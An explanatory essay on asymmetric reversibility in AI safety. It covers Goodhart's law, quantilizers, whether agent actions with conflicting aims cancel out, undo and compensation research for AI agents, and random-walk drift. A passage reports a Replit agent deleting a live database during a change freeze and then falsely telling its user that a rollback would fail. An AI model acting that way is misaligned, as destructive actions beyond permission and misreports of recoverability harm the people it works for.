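# Asymmetric reversibility: why actions with conflicting aims may not cancel out

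## The argument that varied aims cancel out

Asymmetric reversibility means that a step one way is easier, cheaper or more likely to last than the step that would undo it. Deleting a file takes a moment, but recovering it may be impossible. A committee can create a job in an afternoon, but whoever fills it will then argue for keeping it, which makes it harder to abolish. Asymmetric reversibility matters in computing, accounting and law, and more recently in AI safety, the field that studies how to keep AI systems from doing harm. In AI safety, it affects whether many small actions, taken by AI systems for different and often conflicting purposes, leave the world roughly unchanged.

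Optimizing hard for an imperfect measure tends to make the measure less reliable, so some researchers have proposed AI systems that optimize only mildly. But many mild efforts might add up to the same effect as a strong one. One reply is that they add up only if they share an objective, and otherwise offset each other.

### Goodhart's law

To optimize is to search among possible actions for those that score highest on some measure. The measure is usually a proxy for something that people care about but cannot write down exactly. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) traces the trouble with proxies to the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse" once people use it for control. In a mild case, a coach who picks basketball players by height alone will get a team that plays somewhat worse than the general link between height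 and skill led him to expect. A stronger search can leave the range in which the proxy and the goal are correlated, and a weak search may give no warning of this because it stays inside that range.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a numerical example in which a language model can answer a question in three ways. By default, it gives the first answer 49% of the time, the second 49% and the third 2%. The answers' true acceptability is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, respectively. A proxy that mixes acceptability with an irrelevant feature, strongest in the third answer, scores them 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. The proxy ranks the two common answers correctly, but a system that always picks the highest-scoring answer gives the third, least acceptable answer every time.

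Something similar happens in actual training. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a language model trained for legal reasoning with a proxy reward that favoured surface features such as citations and legal jargon. Over about 15,000 scored answers, the proxy reward rose from -0.5 to +1.7, while the true reward stayed flat near zero. The model learned to sound like a lawyer, but its legal reasoning did not improve. It did not reliably get worse either, and the paper does not claim that it did.

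How much harm the pushing does depends on the error in the proxy. According to *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), selecting for a high proxy score keeps helping if extreme values are more common in the true goal than in the error. If they are more common in the error, selection increasingly picks out mistakes, so the benefit fades to nothing, and in the worst cases further selection lowers the true goal. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that optimizing against an imperfect learned reward can eventually reduce performance, as judged by a stronger reward model. Goodhart's law is therefore a tendency with known exceptions, but whether an exception applies depends on facts about the error that a designer often won't know.

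### Mild optimization and the quantilizer

If strong optimization is the problem, an obvious remedy is mild optimization, which means pursuing an objective with deliberately limited effort or selectivity instead of seeking the best possible option. Arbital's *Mild optimization*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, gives the example of a system that, when asked to paint one car pink, paints one car pink and stops. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) gives the idea some formal support. It proves that a sufficiently capable agent maximizing a proxy will bring about catastrophe unless the proxy carries an astronomical amount of information about the true goal. It also proves that, under a further condition, some proxy will improve on present performance if designers constrain the agent's capabilities enough, however little information they can supply about the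 goal.

Defining "less" is difficult. As Arbital points out, asking an agent only for a plan that is good enough, such as one with a 95% chance of producing one pink car, permits mildness but doesn't require it. A plan that converts a whole region of space into pink cars also meets the 95% threshold.

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a more exact rule in 2015. Her quantilizer is an agent that ranks a baseline set of actions by its objective and picks at random from the top fraction *q*. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) suggests that the baseline might be the actions a human could take, weighted by how likely a human is to take them. Demski and Garrabrant compare this to picking from a large heap of apples that contains one rotten apple. A random pick is very probably safe, but a search for the apple that scores highest on some flawed test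 might select the rotten one.

In the earlier example with three answers, a system with *q* = 0.5 discards the lower-scoring half of the baseline. It keeps all of the third answer (2 parts in 100) and most of the first (48 parts), so it gives the first answer 96% of the time.

| How the system picks | Average proxy score | Average true acceptability |
|---|---|---|
| At random from the baseline | 0.552 | 0.743 |
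| Quantilizer, *q* = 0.5 | 0.621 | 0.880 |
| Quantilizer, *q* = 0.1 | 0.624 | 0.800 |
| Always the highest score | 0.640 | 0.400 |

Mild selection beats both no selection and full selection here. A designer could not use the proxy column to decide where to stop, though, because it keeps rising slowly while acceptability falls. Demski and Garrabrant make the same complaint in general terms, that adjusting *q* seems to improve performance until the system fails, possibly suddenly. They also ask where a trustworthy baseline would come from. Taylor proved a bound on how much expected harm the selection can add to the baseline's own, but it covers only a single selection, and a working AI system makes a long series of them.

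### The compounding argument

According to the compounding argument, many weakly optimized steps can together have the effect of strong optimization. Suppose an agent takes ten steps, picking each at random from the top tenth of what a human might do at that point. No single step is remarkable, but all ten are in the top tenth every time. A human acting from the baseline, with each step independent of the others, would do this only once in ten billion tries. The agent's course of action as a whole is therefore not mild, even though each step is. The baseline was safe because it was ordinary, so its safety no longer extends to what the agent is doing. MIRI concedes part of this, saying that ordinary quantilizers "behave poorly in repeated games".

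Mildness can also fail more quickly. A mild agent might find it convenient to build a second agent that optimizes without restraint, and Arbital treats preventing this as the key unsolved part of the problem. The compounding argument is more troubling in one respect, because it can apply even if no such agent is built and every step obeys the rule.

Strong optimization requires the steps to combine so that the end state scores far higher on some objective than it would under ordinary behaviour. The figure of one in ten billion doesn't measure this, because it would be the same if each of the ten steps served a different objective. Each step would still be in the top tenth of some ranking. A sequence of steps with unrelated purposes can therefore be very unlikely under the baseline without leading to an end state that scores unusually high on any objective.

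### The cancellation claim

The argument leaves room for the cancellation claim, that steps taken for varied, conflicting objectives offset each other and so produce little net change. This is a natural position to take, and Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, comes close to it. She imagines a world full of AI systems with different goals. Some trade stocks, make films or direct traffic, while one tries to win an election for the Democrats and another tries to make Walmart profitable. In her account, that world looks much like the present one because such systems would behave like people doing a job and would not try to make everything serve their goals. She does not say that their effects would offset each other.

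The argument that varied aims cancel out starts from elementary probability. Suppose a walker on a line tosses a fair coin before each step to decide whether to go left or right. Over many such walks, the average finishing point is the starting point. In a single walk of 10,000 steps, the walker typically ends about 100 steps away, the square root of the number taken, while someone who took every step in the same direction would end 10,000 steps away. About 99% of the random walker's steps therefore cancel out. If AI systems push some quantity up for one purpose and down for another, with no shared bias in either direction, their net effect should be similarly small compared with their total activity.

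Independent errors also tend to cancel out when averaged. If a hundred people estimate a weight and each is typically off by ten kilograms, in unrelated directions, the average of their estimates will typically be off by one kilogram. Averaging does not reduce an error that everyone shares. How far an AI system's errors cancel out therefore depends on whether they vary between attempts or repeat one consistent mistake, which researchers have begun to measure.

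Opposed aims may cancel out more fully than random ones. In a random walk, nothing pulls the walker back, so the typical distance from the start keeps growing, though slowly. People with opposed aims have more reason to push back the further things move against them. If one department's requests fill the company's disks, the department that pays for the disks will ask for more deletions, and the amount of stored data will stay near some level instead of drifting. On this version of the argument, which seems to be the strongest, disagreement among the people instructing AI systems is a safeguard, and a world where many mild agents serve many masters is safer than a world with one master.

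Grace's own discussion shows a difficulty with this argument. She describes one person who wants everything to be red and another who wants everything to be a cube. The wishes are compatible, since everything could be a red cube, but the two people are at odds if both projects need the same scarce energy. Each project uses up some of that energy, and competing for it doesn't replace any, so more projects leave less. Actions taken for different or even conflicting aims can therefore all deplete the same resource.

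### What cancellation requires

An AI agent might do clerical work for a company and take instructions from several departments. The records office wants it to store documents, and the privacy office wants it to delete them. Some managers ask it to buy equipment, and the finance department asks it to return what nobody uses. Operations wants staff to have access to more systems and security wants them to have less, so the agent grants and revokes permissions all day. No department has bad intentions and the agent pursues no plan of its own, so the cancellation claim should be at least as likely to hold here as anywhere else.

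For the agent's steps to cancel as the walker's do, four things must be true:

1. Each step has an inverse, that is, another step that restores the earlier state.
2. Someone later is able and willing to apply it.
3. Undoing costs no more than doing.
4. The order of the steps does not matter.

The four conditions are easy to overlook because they are built into the random walk. Every step left has a step right of equal length, the walker can always take it, neither direction takes more effort, and the order of the steps doesn't affect the final position. Variety in the walker's motives doesn't guarantee any of these conditions.

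In an office, not all opposing actions can undo each other. Granting a permission and revoking it each undo the other, at least on paper. Deleting a document undoes storing it, but storing it again undoes the deletion only if somebody has kept a copy.

An inverse action is also useless if nobody can perform it. Suppose the security team has the agent revoke an administrator's account, and the operations team asks for it back the next morning. If that was the only account with the right to restore accounts, the request fails, even though the software still has a restore command. In other cases, someone could reverse the action but nobody tries to. The team that asked for a subscription may have disbanded, for example, leaving no one who remembers to cancel it.

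Cost can also keep opposing actions from cancelling out, though less obviously. Suppose the agent orders a chair for $400 and returns it the following week, and the supplier keeps $60 as a restocking fee. After fifty such rounds the company has no chairs and $3,000 less. When undoing an action costs more than doing it, people will also undo it less often, so some of the chairs will stay. Money is lost even when the two steps cost the same. Grace (2021) mentions a traveller who pays to get to Paris and then pays to get back. The traveller is home again but has spent both fares. Equal costs may keep the two steps equally likely, but the steps restore the starting point only if we ignore the money spent.

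People are most likely to miss the condition that the order of the actions must not matter. For example, the records office asks an agent to copy a folder to the archive, and the privacy office asks it to delete the folder. If the agent handles requests as they arrive, the documents survive in the archive only if the copy request came first, because the agent cannot copy a folder it has already deleted.

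### Return, direction and purpose

If any of these conditions fails, the cancellation claim is weaker, but that alone does not establish the compounding argument. The compounding argument also depends on three questions, each of which must be answered separately.

Cancelling out could mean that the world returns to its earlier state. For the office, this means comparing the files, accounts and permissions before and after. They may differ without having moved in any particular direction. After a year of conflicting requests about how to arrange the shared folders, nobody may be able to reconstruct the original arrangement, yet the company can still have as many folders as before, and they can be just as useful.

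Actions with opposed aims can still move some quantity steadily in one direction. With the restocking fees, every return lowers the bank balance and no later order raises it. The balance therefore trends downward even though the instructions are opposed, and more activity on both sides lowers it further.

It is unclear whether that movement serves any objective. The managers wanted chairs, the finance department wanted savings, and neither wanted to pay fees. The supplier gains but did not steer the agent. Watching the balance fall will not settle the question because, as Grace notes in discussing the traveller, any observed sequence of behaviour is consistent with pursuing some goal. Calling the loss optimization would require evidence that the steps happened because of where they led.

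## When one action can undo another: files, databases and messages

### Deletion and the need for a copy

Suppose a shared folder holds a single letter. Whatever the letter says, deleting it leaves the same empty folder. Deletion is therefore a many-to-one function, which has no inverse, so nobody can work out from the empty folder what to write back. Creating the letter can be undone because the only earlier state to return to is the empty folder.

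A copy prevents this loss. If the archive holds the same text, deleting different letters leaves different results, so the deletion can be undone as long as the copy lasts.

Overwriting destroys information in the same way. If an agent sets a yes-or-no field to "no" for 1,000 customers, the result is the same whichever of the 2^1,000 possible lists of values it replaced. If another department then asks the agent to set every field to "yes", that will almost certainly not restore the original values.

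Totals can hide this kind of loss. If a company stores a new letter for every letter it deletes, the number of files stays the same, but the deleted letters are gone. Storing and deleting can therefore cancel out in the amount of data without restoring the lost content.

A case from July 2025 shows how much undoing a deletion depends on having a saved copy. Jason Lemkin, a software entrepreneur, was testing an AI agent from Replit, a platform for building software through plain-language instructions. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, during a freeze meant to prevent changes. The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback, which returns a system to an earlier saved state, would not work. The rollback did work, according to a post by Lemkin that the news site LatestLY reproduced, although Fortune describes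 the recovery as manual. Replit had already documented that a rollback reverses database changes, according to The Stack.

The deletion was reversible because the platform had kept an earlier version. Lemkin could still have lost the data, because he seems to have believed the agent at first, and people don't try to restore a copy they think is gone. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said afterwards that the company was automatically separating development databases from live ones and improving its rollback system. Decisions like these, made before anything goes wrong, partly determine how reversible a deletion is.

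A few days later, the software blogger Vanlightly came across another case, in which Google's Gemini CLI agent deleted files belonging to Anurag Gupta, who was only experimenting with it. Cases like these become public because somebody posts about them, so they cannot show how often agents delete data or how often the owners recover it.

### Disclosure

Copies allow a deleted file to be restored, but they also make disclosure irreversible. If an agent emails a price list to forty customers, the company may be able to delete the stored message, but it can't remove the prices from the customers' memories, notes or backups. Customers may forget the prices, and the prices may go out of date, but the sender cannot make either happen. If an office repeatedly publishes a document for one department and withdraws it for another, the page is gone after each withdrawal, but a few more people may have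 read it.

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, propose five levels of reversibility for the actions of AI agents. They assign the least reversible level to deliberately sending content to outsiders, even when the software can delete the stored message. They don't apply this rule to incidental notifications. If changing a calendar entry also sends an alert, they classify the action by whether someone can change the entry back. They acknowledge that a reviewer who counts every alert as a disclosure will assign higher levels than they do.

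Developers can choose what an AI agent remembers, but they have no such control over a customer who has read a message. Yu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection*, built a recovery system that saves a checkpoint before each of an agent's actions. When an attempt goes wrong, the system restores the environment and the agent's working context to an earlier checkpoint but keeps what the agent learned, such as why the attempt failed. It raised average success rates by up to 6.57 percentage points over the methods they compared it with.

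### Compensation and the saga pattern

Many actions have no exact inverse, but their effects can still be compensated for. Database designers dealt with this problem long before AI agents existed. A database normally applies either every change in a transaction or none of them. A transaction that runs for hours can keep shorter ones waiting. In *Sagas*, Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987) proposed splitting a long transaction into a sequence of smaller ones, which they called a saga, and letting other users' transactions run in between. If the sequence stops partway, the system runs compensating transactions to amend what the completed part has done.

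The drawback of this arrangement is that other people can see and act on each completed part before the whole saga has finished. Suppose a saga reserves the last seat on a flight, fails at the payment stage and releases the seat. This compensation corrects the database, but it doesn't undo what people did in the meantime. A customer who saw a full flight may have booked with another airline.

*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) applies the idea to AI agents whose users change their instructions mid-task. It sorts actions into four classes.

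| Class | What it means | Their examples |
|---|---|---|
| Idempotent | The action leaves the outside world unchanged | Reading a file, querying a database |
| Reversible | Another action restores the earlier state exactly | Creating a file, setting a flag |
| Compensable | No exact inverse exists, but another action makes the result acceptable under the new instructions | Sending an email and then a correction, cancelling a ticket for a fee |
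| Irreversible | No compensation exists, or its cost is prohibitive | A settled payment, deleting unique data without a backup |

An agent can undo the deletion of a file if it has kept a copy, but not if the file was unique. Classifying a command as reversible or irreversible therefore requires knowing the circumstances in which it is run.

Their main proposition concerns a new instruction that conflicts with something the agent has already done. If the earlier action was idempotent, there is nothing to undo. If it was reversible, the agent must perform the inverse, which usually takes little effort. If it was compensable, the agent must accept a loss that planning can no longer prevent. If it was irreversible, the agent cannot fully meet the new instruction. For example, an agent that has paid a non-refundable deposit on a hall cannot comply with a later instruction to spend nothing on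 halls. The proposition applies equally to an agent that takes orders from several departments, because an order from one can conflict with work already done for another.

The proof is short because each case follows from the definition of its class, so the proposition is only as informative as the classification. The irreversible class includes some actions that could be compensated for but would take too many resources, so "cannot" in the proposition does not always mean impossible. Zhai and colleagues leave out the time and computing power that an agent has already used, because these do not affect how far to roll back. Both matter to the cancellation claim, however, because conflicting instructions use them up.

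Compensation also depends on who judges the result. By definition, it must produce a state that is acceptable under the new instructions, which is clear enough when one user gives all of them. When departments disagree, a correction to an email may satisfy the sales team but not the legal team, so the same email can be compensable for sales and irreversible for legal.

### What an agent loses when instructions change

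Zhai and colleagues tested their ideas on StreamBench, a set of three simulated office tasks: planning an event, arranging travel, and writing and publishing a report. Each task takes 12 to 15 steps. They set the reversibility ratio, the share of available tools that are idempotent or reversible, to 1.0, 0.75, 0.5 or 0.25. As soon as the agent took its first step that was not exactly reversible, they sent it an instruction that contradicted that step. For example, after the agent sent out a proposal for an indoor dinner, they might tell it that the event was now an outdoor barbecue.

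They ran the tasks 1,008 times with the language model DeepSeek-V3 and had a separate copy of a DeepSeek model score each result from 1 to 5 against the revised instructions. An agent given the revised instructions from the start averaged 3.79, which indicates what was achievable. An agent that ignored the change averaged 1.99, and one that read the new instruction and continued without undoing anything averaged 2.78. Undoing everything and restarting averaged 3.17 but discarded 11.4 completed steps per run. Zhai and colleagues' method goes back only to the earliest conflicting action, compensates for what followed and continues from there. It averaged 3.07, statistically indistinguishable from a full restart, and discarded 0.78 steps per run.

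Knowing which actions conflict with the new instructions can therefore save a lot of work. The results are less clear on whether revisions become steadily harder to accommodate as the reversibility ratio falls.

| Average quality at a reversibility ratio of | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knew the revised instructions from the start | 3.89 | 3.83 | 3.52 | 3.36 |
| Went back to the earliest conflict | 3.70 | 3.06 | 2.84 | 2.92 |
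| Started again | 3.93 | 3.07 | 2.80 | 2.67 |
| Carried on without undoing anything | 3.70 | 2.78 | 2.96 | 2.92 |
| Ignored the change | 1.96 | 2.47 | 2.15 | 1.93 |

Scores for the proposed method fall sharply once some tools are not exactly reversible, then change little. The agent that knew everything from the start also did worse at lower ratios of exactly reversible tools, although it had nothing to undo, so those tasks must have been harder for some other reason. The gap between the two agents' scores is therefore a fairer measure. From the highest ratio to the lowest, it is 0.19, 0.77, 0.68 and 0.44, so it widens when the first compensable tools appear and then narrows. The paper's text gives the last gap as 0.87, which does not match its table. At the two lowest ratios, carrying on without undoing anything did at least as well as the proposed method.

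These figures need some caution because they do not average to the overall scores. Carrying on regardless scored 2.78 overall, the same as its lowest score at any single ratio. The benefit of undoing also depended on the model. With Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, the proposed method averaged 2.07 and ignoring the change averaged 2.08.

The main experiment tests compensation more than irreversibility. In the first eight steps of every task, the agent only reads or drafts. The contradictory instruction arrives right after the ninth, which typically sends a message, and before the agent has paid for anything. Zhai and colleagues examined later changes with a scripted stand-in for the language model. When the change arrived after every compensable and irreversible action was complete, all the methods scored between 2.89 and 3.11. This matches the proposition's prediction, though a scripted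 model makes the test weaker. All the tools were also simulated, so no messages reached real people.

### Problems with the classes and the ratio

The formal definition of the first class, actions that never need undoing, is mistaken. Zhai and colleagues require only that an action be idempotent, meaning that doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once. They add that such actions do not change the outside world, but idempotence doesn't imply that. Deleting a file is idempotent, since there is nothing left to delete the second time, and so is setting a field to "no" for every customer. On this condition alone, both would count as actions that never need undoing. The right condition is that performing the action once changes nothing, and their examples of reading and searching mostly fit it.

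Even reading can have outside effects. An agent that fetches a web page sends a request to somebody else's server, and the address it requests can carry private information. Waghmare and Sufi replayed 2,158 recorded agent runs to see which actions various approval rules would have paused. They could link 29 successful attacks to a particular action. A rule that paused only actions that write something caught 18 of these. A rule that also covered outgoing requests made after the agent had read data caught all 29, but it caught the extra 11 only because it treated web retrieval as a possible leak. This is a small, selected group of runs, but it shows that a read-only action can still affect something outside the agent.

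A different problem with the reversibility ratio, *ρ*, is that it counts the tools an agent has, not how often it uses each one. Zhai and colleagues state, without proof, that a run of *n* steps will contain on average at least (1 − *ρ*)*n* actions with unavoidable costs. This holds only if the agent uses its tools equally often or uses the less reversible ones more. For an agent with four tools, one of which makes payments, *ρ* is 0.75, so the formula predicts an average of at least five such actions in twenty steps. But the agent might look things up nineteen times and make one payment.

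StreamBench contains a counterexample to the formula. The first eight of the event-planning task's fifteen steps only read or draft, so at most seven can be compensable or irreversible. At a ratio of 0.25, the formula requires more than eleven. It also assigns a cost to every such action, whereas the proposition does so only for those that conflict with the new instruction. A better estimate is *n* × *p* × *c*, where *p* is the share of steps that use compensable or irreversible tools and *c* is the chance that such a step conflicts with a later instruction. Both *p* and *c* depend on what people ask the agent to do, so a list of tools isn't enough to determine them.

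### Restoring a file can erase a colleague's work

According to Waghmare and Sufi, exact restoration has three requirements:

1. Someone has recorded the earlier state in full.
2. The person or agent responsible can write it back without anyone else's intervention.
3. No outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

A log of who changed what may meet the first requirement but not the other two. Waghmare and Sufi tried to undo changes to files and databases, and found that even meeting all three requirements is not enough if colleagues have kept working in the meantime.

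In the file experiment, an agent edited a text file after the test program had saved a copy. In some trials, a second writer then edited the file. The researchers compared three ways of undoing the agent's edit, each on four versions of the file.

| Later change by someone else | Restore the saved copy | Restore only if nobody has changed the file since | Merge the changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Undoes the edit | Undoes the edit | Undoes the edit |
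| In a different paragraph | Erases the later work | Leaves the file alone | Undoes the edit and keeps the later work |
| On the same line | Erases the later work | Leaves the file alone | Leaves the file alone |

For every version of the file, restoring the saved copy brought back the original exactly but destroyed any edits someone else had made since. This happens because restoring, like deletion, is a many-to-one function. It takes any present state of the file to the same past state.

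SQLite, a widely used database program, behaved similarly. When an agent created a table and someone else added a row to it, deleting the table returned the database to its original state but also erased the row. Comparing the database before and after would have shown a perfect recovery.

With Git, which programmers use to keep successive versions of their code, the agent recorded a new version and a contributor recorded another on top of it. The usual command for stepping back one version then removed the contributor's version from the current history and left the agent's in place, though the contributor's file survived on disk. In all these settings, a guard that first checked for later changes protected the newer work by blocking the undo, which leaves the agent's mistake in place until a person fixes it.

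Some recoveries were incomplete even when nobody else was involved. Undoing a Git merge restored the files but lost the markers of a merge in progress, and deleting one kind of SQLite table left an empty internal table behind. After a browser tab was closed, Chromium and Firefox could restore unsaved text from a plain text box but Safari could not, and none of the three could restore unsaved text from a richer editor.

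Waghmare and Sufi chose these tests to probe particular claims about recovery, using invented files and one writer at a time, so the results do not measure how often later work interferes with an undo. They do show that a clean undo can become impossible as soon as somebody else builds on the change. Replit's rollback carries the same risk, since its documentation, as The Stack quotes it, describes "discarding all changes made after that point". The cancellation claim relies on many people with different aims acting on the same things, but in a shared file or database, more people make it more likely that someone will build on a change before anyone tries to undo it.

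### How many tools have an exact inverse

Waghmare and Sufi also tried to estimate how common irreversible tools are. They compiled a registry of 536 tools that AI agents can use through the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI models to other software. They labelled 333 as having no effect on outside state. Of the other 203, they labelled 31 exactly restorable, 18 compensable and 39 hard to recover from, meaning that recovery needs another person, an outside process or unlimited effort. They labelled the remaining 115 irreversible, or 57% of the tools that change something.

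That figure probably overstates how irreversible agents' actions are. By default, the registry classes each tool by the broadest effect it can have, so a database tool that can both add and delete records gets the class for deletion unless a specific rule lowers it for a safer request. The figure also counts tools rather than uses, a problem it shares with the reversibility ratio.

The labels are drafts that Waghmare and Sufi prepared with AI assistance. Sufi then reviewed 150 of them, mostly by approving ratings that an AI system had proposed, and rated 148. His rating matched the registry's for 75 tools, was less reversible for 67 and was more reversible for 6. Much of the agreement came from tools with no effect. Among the 114 rated tools that change something, his rating matched for 47.

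Sufi reviewed all 31 tools that the registry labelled exactly restorable and kept only one in that class. He moved fifteen to compensable, ten to hard to recover and five to irreversible. If he is right, exact inverses are rarer than the registry suggests. But he is a co-author, he saw the AI system's suggestions before deciding, and some of those suggestions contained errors, so the review gives little independent support to either set of labels. It does suggest that people who broadly agree on the definitions can still disagree about whether an action has an exact inverse, often because they differ on who might have noticed the action or who would have to repair its effects.

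### Scoring partial losses

A safety system can score actions instead of sorting them into classes. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) introduces a gate that checks for a way to undo an agent's proposed action before allowing it. A person first describes how each tool's effects could be undone and rates their confidence in that description as *w*, which can be at most 1. An action with an exact inverse scores *w*. If the inverse works only under some condition, the action scores *w* when the condition holds and 0 when it doesn't. If the action can only be compensated for, it scores *w* × (1 − loss), where the loss is the person's estimate of what compensation fails to recover, such as a cancellation fee. Actions that use up something irreplaceable or have effects outside the system score 0.

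For example, a confidence of 0.95 and a loss of 0.10 give a score of 0.855. A known loss of 14.5% with complete confidence would give the same score, so readers cannot tell from the score alone how much reflects doubt about the remedy and how much reflects what the remedy fails to restore. A sequence of actions gets the score of its lowest-scoring step, and the gate blocks anything below 0.80.

Kang and colleagues tested the gate on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company, with six AI models. None of the airline's tools could be exactly undone by another. Cancelling a booking and making it again produces a new reservation number, so even this pair is only compensable. Average task scores improved in eight of the eighteen combinations of model and business. In a separate test with one model on the airline tasks, a version of the gate that refused almost every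 change did about as well as the full version, with gains of 0.087 and 0.080. The improvement may therefore come from refusing more often rather than from finding the right inverse. The scores measured whether the agent completed its tasks, not whether it avoided harm.

In the shop, the gate most often blocked returns and exchanges of delivered goods, because it classified them as having outside effects. A return lets a customer undo a purchase, even if the shop keeps part of the price. A rule against irreversible actions can therefore block actions that would reverse earlier ones.

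The gate also does not account for small losses that add up. Of 979 plans it approved, 316 relied on compensation, with scores of 0.855 or 0.810. Kang and colleagues add up the losses within a plan, but only to choose between recovery paths, and the total does not affect whether the gate approves the plan. If two departments had an agent book and cancel the same flight a hundred times, at a score of 0.855 each time, the gate would approve every round.

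## What random steps add up to when some are harder to reverse

If an agent books and cancels the same flight a hundred times, the loss is easy to calculate because every round costs the same. In most work, requests arrive in no fixed order, some reversals fail, and the quantity that someone eventually checks has gone up and down many times. We can still use probability theory to calculate how much lasting change to expect.

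### How often a fair walk comes back

After *n* steps, the coin-tossing walker's average position is the starting point, but the walker is typically about √*n* steps away from it. If a step right counts as +1 and a step left as −1, the squared distance from the start is the square of the sum of the steps. Expanding that square gives *n* products of a step with itself, each equal to 1, and products of different steps, which average zero because the tosses are independent. The average squared distance is therefore *n*, so the typical distance is about √*n*.

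So even symmetric steps cancel out only as a share of the steps taken. The typical distance from the start grows from 10 after 100 steps to 100 after 10,000 and 1,000 after a million, while its share of the steps taken falls from 10% to 1% to 0.1%. An office with room for 500 extra files is very unlikely to run out of space within 10,000 balanced requests, but it may well do so within a million, even though a larger share of the requests has cancelled out.

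A walker who is far away may still return. George Pólya showed that a fair walk is certain to return to its starting point on a line or a square grid, but not on a lattice of three or more dimensions. His three-dimensional result dates from 1921, and McCrea and Whipple put the chance of return in that case at 0.34 in 1940, according to *A086230* in OEIS, an online encyclopedia of number sequences. *On Pólya's random walk constants* (Gaunt, Nadarajah and Pogány, 2023) gives the value as 0.3405 and derives a formula for every higher dimension.

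For the office, each dimension is a quantity that can change separately. Suppose each of an agent's requests adds or removes one stored file, subscription or permission, with all six changes equally likely. Each total will return to its starting value again and again, but the chance that all three are ever back at their starting values at the same time is only about a third. An auditor who checked each total separately could therefore find that every one had returned at some point, even if the office never returned to its starting state.

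Never returning to the exact original state is a weak kind of failure, because the later state may still be close to it. On the three-dimensional lattice, the typical distance from the start is only the square root of the number of steps, and all directions are equally likely. Pólya's theorem therefore counts against the idea that varied actions restore the earlier state, but it gives no reason to expect a trend.

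### Unequal reversal produces drift

A trend appears when reversals are less reliable than the steps they are meant to undo. Suppose one department asks the agent to add records and another asks it to remove them, equally often and in random order. Every addition succeeds, but a removal succeeds only with probability *r*. Each request then adds one record with probability 1/2 and removes one with probability *r*/2, so the number of records changes by an average of (1 − *r*)/2 per request.

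This average change per step is the drift. It accumulates in proportion to *n*, while the random scatter around it grows roughly with the square root of *n*, so the accumulated drift eventually exceeds the scatter. The two are equal when *n*(1 − *r*)/2 = √*n*, which gives *n* of about 4/(1 − *r*)². Drift overtakes scatter after about 400 requests if 90% of removals work, and after about 40,000 if 99% work.

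At *r* = 0.9, 10,000 requests add 500 records on average, with a scatter of about 97 (slightly below 100 because failed removals leave the number unchanged). The chance of ending with fewer records than at the start is less than one in a million, because that would take a deviation of more than five times the scatter. At *r* = 0.99, the average gain is 50 and the scatter is about 100, so the number of records still ends below its starting level roughly three times in ten.

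A small difference in reversibility is therefore hard to notice in a short trial. If 99% of removals work, a trial of 1,000 requests would show an average gain of 5 records with a scatter of 32, which is indistinguishable from perfect cancellation. Over a million requests, the gain would be about 5,000, well above the scatter of about 1,000. A company that sees its agent's actions balance out during a pilot has learned little about whether they will balance out over a year.

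Early results can also mislead because repeated returns to the starting level can hide the drift. Bazant, in solutions to a problem set for a course on random walks, shows that a walk that steps right with probability *p* returns to its start with probability 1 − |2*p* − 1|, so any bias makes return uncertain. When 90% of removals work, additions make up about 53% of successful changes, and the number of records has a 95% chance of returning each time it leaves its starting level. On average, it returns 18 times before leaving for good.

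It also won't fall far in the meantime. Finch (2018), in *How Far Might We Walk at Random?*, gives formulas for the extremes of a biased walk. They imply that however long the work goes on, the lowest level reached averages only nine records below the start (99 at *r* = 0.99), while the highest keeps rising.

Drift depends only on the average step, so reversals that always succeed but only partly undo the original have the same effect. For the office chairs, each return recovers $340 of the $400 price, so *r* is 0.85 and the average loss is 0.075 × $400, or $30 per step. Even when every step is fully reversible, drift can arise if requests in one direction are more common, for instance because the departments' objectives share a component.

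The model leaves out that people often try again when something fails. If the second department repeats each failed removal until it works, every removal it wants will eventually happen. The drift disappears, and each removal takes about 1.11 attempts on average instead of one. Removals that work 90% of the time therefore produce lasting change only if the failures are permanent, as when no backup exists, or if nobody follows them up. An undo command's failure rate alone is not enough to tell whether its failures will last.

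### A ratchet that keeps only the highest level

A ratchet is a process that lets a quantity move one way and blocks or hinders its return. Unreliable removal is one example, but some ratchets grow more slowly. Suppose the amount of data in an office follows a fair walk, and the office buys disk space whenever the data no longer fit but never sells any. The disk space then tracks the largest amount of data the office has held so far. A firm whose capital follows the peak in its orders behaves the same way.

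Finch gives the average highest level of a fair walk of *n* steps as approximately √(2*n*/π) − 1/2, or about 0.8 times the square root of *n*. Comtet and Majumdar show in *Precise Asymptotics for a Random Walker's Maximum* that the same rule holds for steps of varying length, measured in units of their typical size, if the step distribution is symmetric and has finite variance.

| Number of steps | Typical distance of a fair walk | Average highest level of a fair walk | Average gain when 99% of reversals work | Average gain when 90% of reversals work |
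|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 7 | 0.5 | 5 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 79 | 50 | 500 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 797 | 5,000 | 50,000 |

After 100 steps, the office that never sells a disk has gained more than the office with unreliable removals, but after a million steps it has gained far less.

The slow growth follows from a symmetry argument in an appendix to *The scaling limit of fair Peano paths* (2021). Once a fair walk reaches some level, say 80, its later steps are as likely to carry it up as down. Every walk that reaches 80 and finishes below it therefore has an equally likely mirror image that finishes the same distance above. This makes the chance of having reached 80 about twice the chance of finishing above it, so it is about equal to the chance of finishing more than 80 steps from the start in either direction. The highest level reached thus has much the same distribution as the final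 distance from the start, and both grow with the square root of *n*.

The two ratchets differ in when they advance. With unreliable removals, every request has the same chance of leaving a lasting addition, whatever the current level. The disk space grows only when the data are at their previous peak and rise again, and a fair walk is at its peak less and less often. Around the hundredth step, about one step in 25 sets a new record, and around the ten-thousandth, only about one in 250 does. If the data drift upward, new records don't keep getting rarer, and Finch's formulas show the highest level growing in proportion to the number of steps.

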